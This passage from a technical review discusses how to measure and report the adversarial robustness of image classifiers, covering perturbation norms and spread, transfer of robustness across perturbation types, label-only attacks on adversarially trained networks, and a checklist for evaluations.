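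Even within one norm, perturbations of equal size can be spread very differently across the input. An ℓ1 length of 4 could mean changing four values by 1 each or 400 values by 0.01 each. Shirian and colleagues measure this spread with effective support, the squared ℓ1 length divided by the squared ℓ2 length, which is 4 in the first case and 400 in the second. On 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network, a cap of 32/255 or less on the change to each value kept at least 95% of the attack's success. At nearly equal ℓ1 lengths on CIFAR-10, capping lowered the median largest change from 0.306 to 0.063 and raised the median effective support from 37 to 90.

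Results for adversarially trained networks were less predictable. For two networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, every cap that Shirian and colleagues tried reduced APGD's success by more than 5%. Another attack, SLIDE, kept its success on the ImageNet network with a cap of only 4/255. But SLIDE fooled that network on just 6% of images, compared with 21% for APGD, so the SLIDE result may reflect a weak search. You can't tell from an ℓ1 distance alone whether a model is vulnerable to a few large changes or to many small ones.

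### Unfamiliar perturbations and attackers who see only labels

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests whether robustness to one kind of perturbation extends to others. It uses "robust generalization" to mean this, not robustness on unseen images. The study fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small image datasets with two adversarial losses, always at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. It then tested them on 23 types of perturbation. Twelve come from running AutoAttack's four attacks in three norms, and eleven are common corruptions such as snow, blur and compression.

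The study computed rank correlations between accuracy on clean images, under attacks in each norm, and under common corruptions. After full fine-tuning, the average absolute correlation was 0.80 overall, 0.85 for large networks and 0.61 for small ones. Robustness in one test is therefore a fair guide to robustness in another when choosing among large networks, but a weaker guide among small ones.

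These correlations are limited evidence of safety. A correlation between rankings can be high even if every network does badly on one type of perturbation. Taking absolute values also means that a strong trade-off between two types counts the same as strong agreement. And some networks may have learned the task better than others, which would improve their accuracy under every perturbation. The accuracies are more direct evidence. On two of the six datasets, the best networks were more than 80% accurate under every type of perturbation, at the single budget tested in each norm.

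The attacker's knowledge also affects how much protection a longer distance gives. *Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword* compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet images. Adversarial training raised the ℓ2 length of the perturbation DeepFool needed from 0.209 to 3.618, a factor of about 17. The increase was smaller for attacks that use only the predicted label, especially when they could make few queries. Adversarial training flattens the decision boundary, which makes its normal easier for these attacks to estimate. The flatter boundary also helped DeepFool, whose median number of iterations fell from four to two.

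The paper concludes that adversarial training helps less against realistic attackers, but the adversarially trained network still needed longer perturbations than the ordinary one for any given number of queries. The ratio between the two lengths can shrink because a label-only attack does badly on the ordinary network. Suppose the true distances to the decision boundary are 0.2 for the ordinary network and 3.6 for the adversarially trained one. If an attack overshoots tenfold on the ordinary network's curved boundary and twofold on the other network's flat one, it finds lengths of 2 and 7.2. The ratio drops from 18 to 3.6, although the adversarially trained network is no easier to attack.

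The ratio also varies between attacks with full access to the network. For the wide CIFAR-10 networks that Rony and colleagues tested, adversarial training increased the average perturbation length about 2.9 times when measured with DeepFool and 5.1 times when measured with the best of three attacks. Results also differ between label-only attacks. GeoDA, which assumes a nearly flat boundary, did about as well as HSJA on the ordinary network but much better on the adversarially trained one, so testing with HSJA alone would have overstated the second network's robustness.

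### What an evaluation should report

A claim that one model is more robust than another should come with:

- the norm, the pixel scale and the full robustness curve, from clean accuracy at a budget of zero to the budget where accuracy reaches zero
- AutoAttack accuracy at the standard budget, so that others can compare it with published results
- the attacks behind the curve, with their software versions, losses, steps and restarts, and the shortest perturbation found for each image
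- the share of images on which each attack failed with no size limit, and whether success ever fell when the budget grew
- results in at least one norm that training didn't use, and under a label-only attack if that is the realistic threat
- the number of test images and the resulting uncertainty

An evaluation that reports average boundary distance should also explain how it counts images that the model misclassified or on which the attack failed. Rony and colleagues leave failed attacks out of their mean but include them in their median, using the distance to a plain grey image. For DeepFool on Mądry's MNIST network, the mean is 4.96 and the median is 5.29, partly because the mean omits the 8.4% of images on which DeepFool failed.

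To claim that larger or smaller perturbations are more informative, a study has to state what they are informative about, such as the boundary's position, its normal or the classes, and what the observer can see. It should report the perturbations' actual lengths, not only the attack's budget, and how many perturbations crossed the boundary. It should also compare perturbations of matched length that differ in direction or concentration. Shirian and colleagues did this by rerunning the uncapped attack on each image with the length that the capped attack had used.
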